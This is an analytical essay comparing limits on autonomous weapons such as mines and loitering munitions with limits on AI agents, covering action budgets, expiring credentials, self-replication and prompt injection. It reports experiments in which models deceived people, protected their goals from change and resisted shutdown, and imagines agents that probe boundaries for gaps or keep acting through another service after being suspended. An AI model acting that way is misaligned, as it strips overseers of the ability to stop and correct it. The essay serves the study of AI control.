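In the tank-hunting example, the cap on engagements was the only limit that worked no matter how wrong the commander's estimates were. An action budget for an AI agent has the same advantage, but the effects of actions vary far more than those of strikes. An agent could use 1,000 actions to read web pages, or a single action to transfer everything in a company's account. The budget should therefore count irreversible actions and allow only a few.

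*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends a bounded brief and a budget for delegated work. Someone also has to approve irreversible actions beforehand because, as the paper points out, if an agent asks afterwards, "the interaction is notification rather than control".

A cap on an AI agent's actions has to include the actions of any helpers it starts. If an agent may start five helpers, each of which may start five more, and the agent and every helper get 50 actions each, the total comes to 1,550. Armies likewise have to cap strikes across all operations, because a cap on each operation doesn't limit the total if the number of operations is unlimited.

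Self-deactivation is probably the weapons limit that carries over best to AI agents. A battery-powered mine stops working when its battery runs out, without anyone sending a signal. An operator can do the same for an agent by issuing passwords that expire at a set time unless a person renews them. Because the service that accepts the password checks whether it has expired, the agent cannot keep its access by ignoring an instruction.

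Even the numerical limits on mines have a counterpart in AI. Richard and colleagues describe "behavioral contracts", which an agent satisfies if it keeps to the rules with at least a stated probability. A regulator could set a maximum failure rate for agents, much as Amended Protocol II does for mines. But as with the Gators, performance in tests may not match performance in use.

Stopping an agent can be harder than stopping a munition, because the agent may have passed work to other programs. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* imagines a military logistics system whose operator suspends its authority to redirect shipments. The screen confirms the order, but another agent keeps issuing changes through a separate service. The article's practical test of control is whether accountable people can prevent, interrupt or contain actions outside the authorised scope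 in the time available. To meet that test, the operator would need independent records of what every program did after the order, because the screen alone is not enough.

### Software can be copied and restarted

A Lancet comes down after about 40 minutes whatever its software does, and an expendable munition strikes only once. These physical limits hold even when every other limit has failed. Software has no such limits, because people can copy it, save its state and restart it.

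Mines are the weapon most comparable to AI agents, since some stay live for decades, but mines cannot copy themselves. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) lists self-replication as one way agents that resist human control could do more harm. Scharre said in 2020 that he worried about software that replicates, gathers resources and adapts, even if it has no goal that anyone would recognise. For now, an agent that runs only on its developer's computers stops when the developer switches them off. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, no one can switch off every copy.

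A munition ages in storage, but its target profile normally stays as the crew left it. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent that remembers earlier work can behave differently from one week to the next even though nobody has changed its version. In one of their scenarios, a system maintains a picture of shipping from one watch to the next. It hands over its own inferences together with the previous watch's observations, and the new officer cannot tell them apart. They suggest setting conditions under which test results expire and naming someone to be responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

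### An agent may look for a way round its limits

A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* points out that a radar-seeking missile will attack a radar even if the radar is on top of a school. The missile cannot take the school into account, or work out that a longer flight or a wider boundary would help it find a radar.

A capable agent can work out such things. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* cites experiments in which models deceived people, protected their goals from change and resisted shutdown. Researchers generally design such experiments to provoke this behaviour, so they are better evidence that models can behave this way than of how often they do.

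A boundary that is adequate for a munition may not be adequate for an AI agent that has a reason to search for gaps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a boundary has one gap in 10,000 places. A munition that reaches it at a random place has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through. An agent that tries the places in turn needs about 5,000 attempts on average, which takes about 42 minutes at two attempts a second. Engineers can therefore describe the munition's boundary by its failure rate, but for the agent they need to know whether there is any gap.

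Designs such as MONA and Thornley's aim to remove an AI's reason to search. The weapons field has no parallel because munitions never had such a reason. Understanding can also make an agent safer, as when Anthropic's research model stopped after concluding that its target was real.

### The effects can outlast the task

A warhead does most of its harm at once, within range of its blast and fragments, but an AI system's output may have no effect until its task is over. If a coding agent puts a flaw into shared software that 1,000 programs use, deleting the agent won't remove the flaw from those programs. Limits on running time and reach constrain the agent only while it works, so people have to check its output separately.

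This checking is harder for general-purpose AI. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) warns that general-purpose agents may spread risks from one system to another, or behave unexpectedly when people use them in contexts nobody anticipated. A weapon with a narrow target class can behave unexpectedly in far fewer ways.

The nearest military precedent is an unexploded mine. Armies are supposed to record where they lay mines so that someone can clear them, and an operator could likewise record everything an AI agent has written or changed. Such a record is much easier to keep in software than it was for the pilots who dropped Gator mines.

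### Enemies and laws

An air-defence crew that learns that the enemy's munitions stop working after two hours can keep its radar off for two hours. Armies therefore have a reason to keep their weapons' limits secret, which makes those limits hard for outsiders to check. A company can usually publish the limits on its agents without much harm to itself, so inspectors and customers could check much more.

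Agents can be attacked too. Richard and colleagues explain that a language model may treat text it retrieves as an instruction, so an attacker can plant commands in a web page. The attacker may want to use the agent's access, whereas a munition's enemy usually wants it to miss. Narrow permissions still help, because an attacker who takes over the agent gains only what the agent could reach.

Limits on weapons can build on the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions, which a commander has to apply. General AI has no equally settled set of tests. Laws on computer crime, contracts and negligence apply to what an agent does, but much of their effect comes after the harm has occurred. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* notes that the question of who is accountable when an AI agent makes a mistake is not new.

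The advantage of weapons law may be smaller than it looks. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that international law governs human decisions and does not cover machines that respond to countless features of their surroundings. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues offer a test that would suit both fields. It requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand its capabilities and possible effects, and that a person's responsibility match their ability and authority to control it. A trained commander will usually meet these requirements more easily than an office worker who has just started using an AI agent.

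### Competition rewards wider limits in both fields

In an interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, Scharre said that militaries have to go faster to keep up. He compared this to stock trading, where people cannot step in within milliseconds, and asked whether a "flash war" could escalate faster than people can control. Software companies, such as the enzyme company whose competitor lets an agent work overnight, face a milder version of the same pressure.

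Some pressures favour keeping people involved. Scharre also pointed out in 2020 that armies want weapons that do what they intend and that the enemy cannot take over. Customers have similar reasons to avoid an AI agent that might empty their bank account. But this restraint depends on distrust of the machines, so it will probably weaken as they become more reliable.

Armies do not always widen limits as far as the technology allows. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) stresses that drones with "last mile" autonomy, such as a target lock provides, do not search vast unbounded areas. A test near Bakhmut in 2024 went further, and according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, ten drones struck a selected area and killed at least two soldiers. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described the method as "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". If that is accurate, the makers were relying on the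 area limit instead of a target class.

### The case for learning from weapons

The best argument for applying the weapons record to AI is that limits do not require anyone to understand how the machine works. The delegates of 1907 could require a drifting mine to stop working within an hour without predicting which ship it would meet. This is attractive for AI because, as Richard and colleagues note, developers cannot interpret the inner workings of advanced models and have to rely mainly on watching how they behave.

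Past weapons failures also offer lessons that apply to AI agents regardless of how intelligent they are. Unrecorded minefields, safeguards that can fail together and unexpected objects that fit a target profile all have direct equivalents for AI agents.

Agents should also be easier to limit than weapons in several ways. Developers can run 141,006 tests of an agent, which no army could afford to do with a missile. They can log each action, undo many of them, and usually keep a link the agent can use to ask for permission. If time limits and boundaries gave partial control of mines on a battlefield, they ought to give more control of software in a company's own data centre.

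This argument is persuasive for agents that do ordinary work with actions people can reverse. It holds only if the agent is not much better at finding gaps than its operators are at closing them.

### The case against

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues most directly against applying the lessons of limited weapons to AI. Limits on a conventional autonomous weapon work because people do the interpreting before launch and leave the machine to match sensor readings. An agent built on a language model takes the initiative, interprets its instructions and changes its memory as it goes. These features also make it useful, so its makers cannot remove them to make the limits work. The paper concludes that armies cannot justifiably use such agents for some purposes, notably combining data and managing battles where lives are at stake.

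*The Controllability Trap* (2026) accepts much of that diagnosis but not the conclusion. It traces six failures of control to particular abilities of AI agents and proposes measures to prevent, detect and correct each failure. Testing is needed to show whether those measures work, and Richard and colleagues found that many of the necessary testing methods are not yet mature.

The history of mines can also support a ban instead of limits. Scharre traces the campaign to ban mines to armies that scattered them from the air and ignored the rules on marking and recording minefields. He calls the argument that armies would be just as careless with autonomous weapons "reasonable and defensible". The same argument applied to AI would mean that limits which need constant effort will lapse when people are busy, however sensible they seem.

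The strongest objection to the comparison is that a powerful enough AI system could do damage that nobody could reverse. Small risks add up over many uses of an AI system, as they do over many weapon launches, but an army can survive a mistaken strike and correct the software. Armies took decades to learn to limit mines, and many people were killed or injured in that time, but people could still clear the fields afterwards. Scharre judged the stakes of autonomous weapons to be big but not existential, leaving aside the idea of connecting them to nuclear launch decisions.

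The weapons record is fair evidence about AI agents that cannot defeat a well-built sandbox and whose mistakes people can repair, but it is poor evidence about more capable systems, because armies have never had to contain weapons that try to escape their limits.

Scharre also thinks that agreeing on some limits for military AI would be valuable even if the particular rules matter little, because it would give governments, scientists and campaigners practice working together. The campaign against autonomous weapons grew out of the network of people and organisations that had worked to ban landmines and cluster munitions.

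But companies build most general AI, and a forum designed for regulating weapons has limited reach over them. The forum is also slow. The CCW's members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and took twelve years to agree on a nonbinding text. When they started, no language model could work on a task for days on its own.
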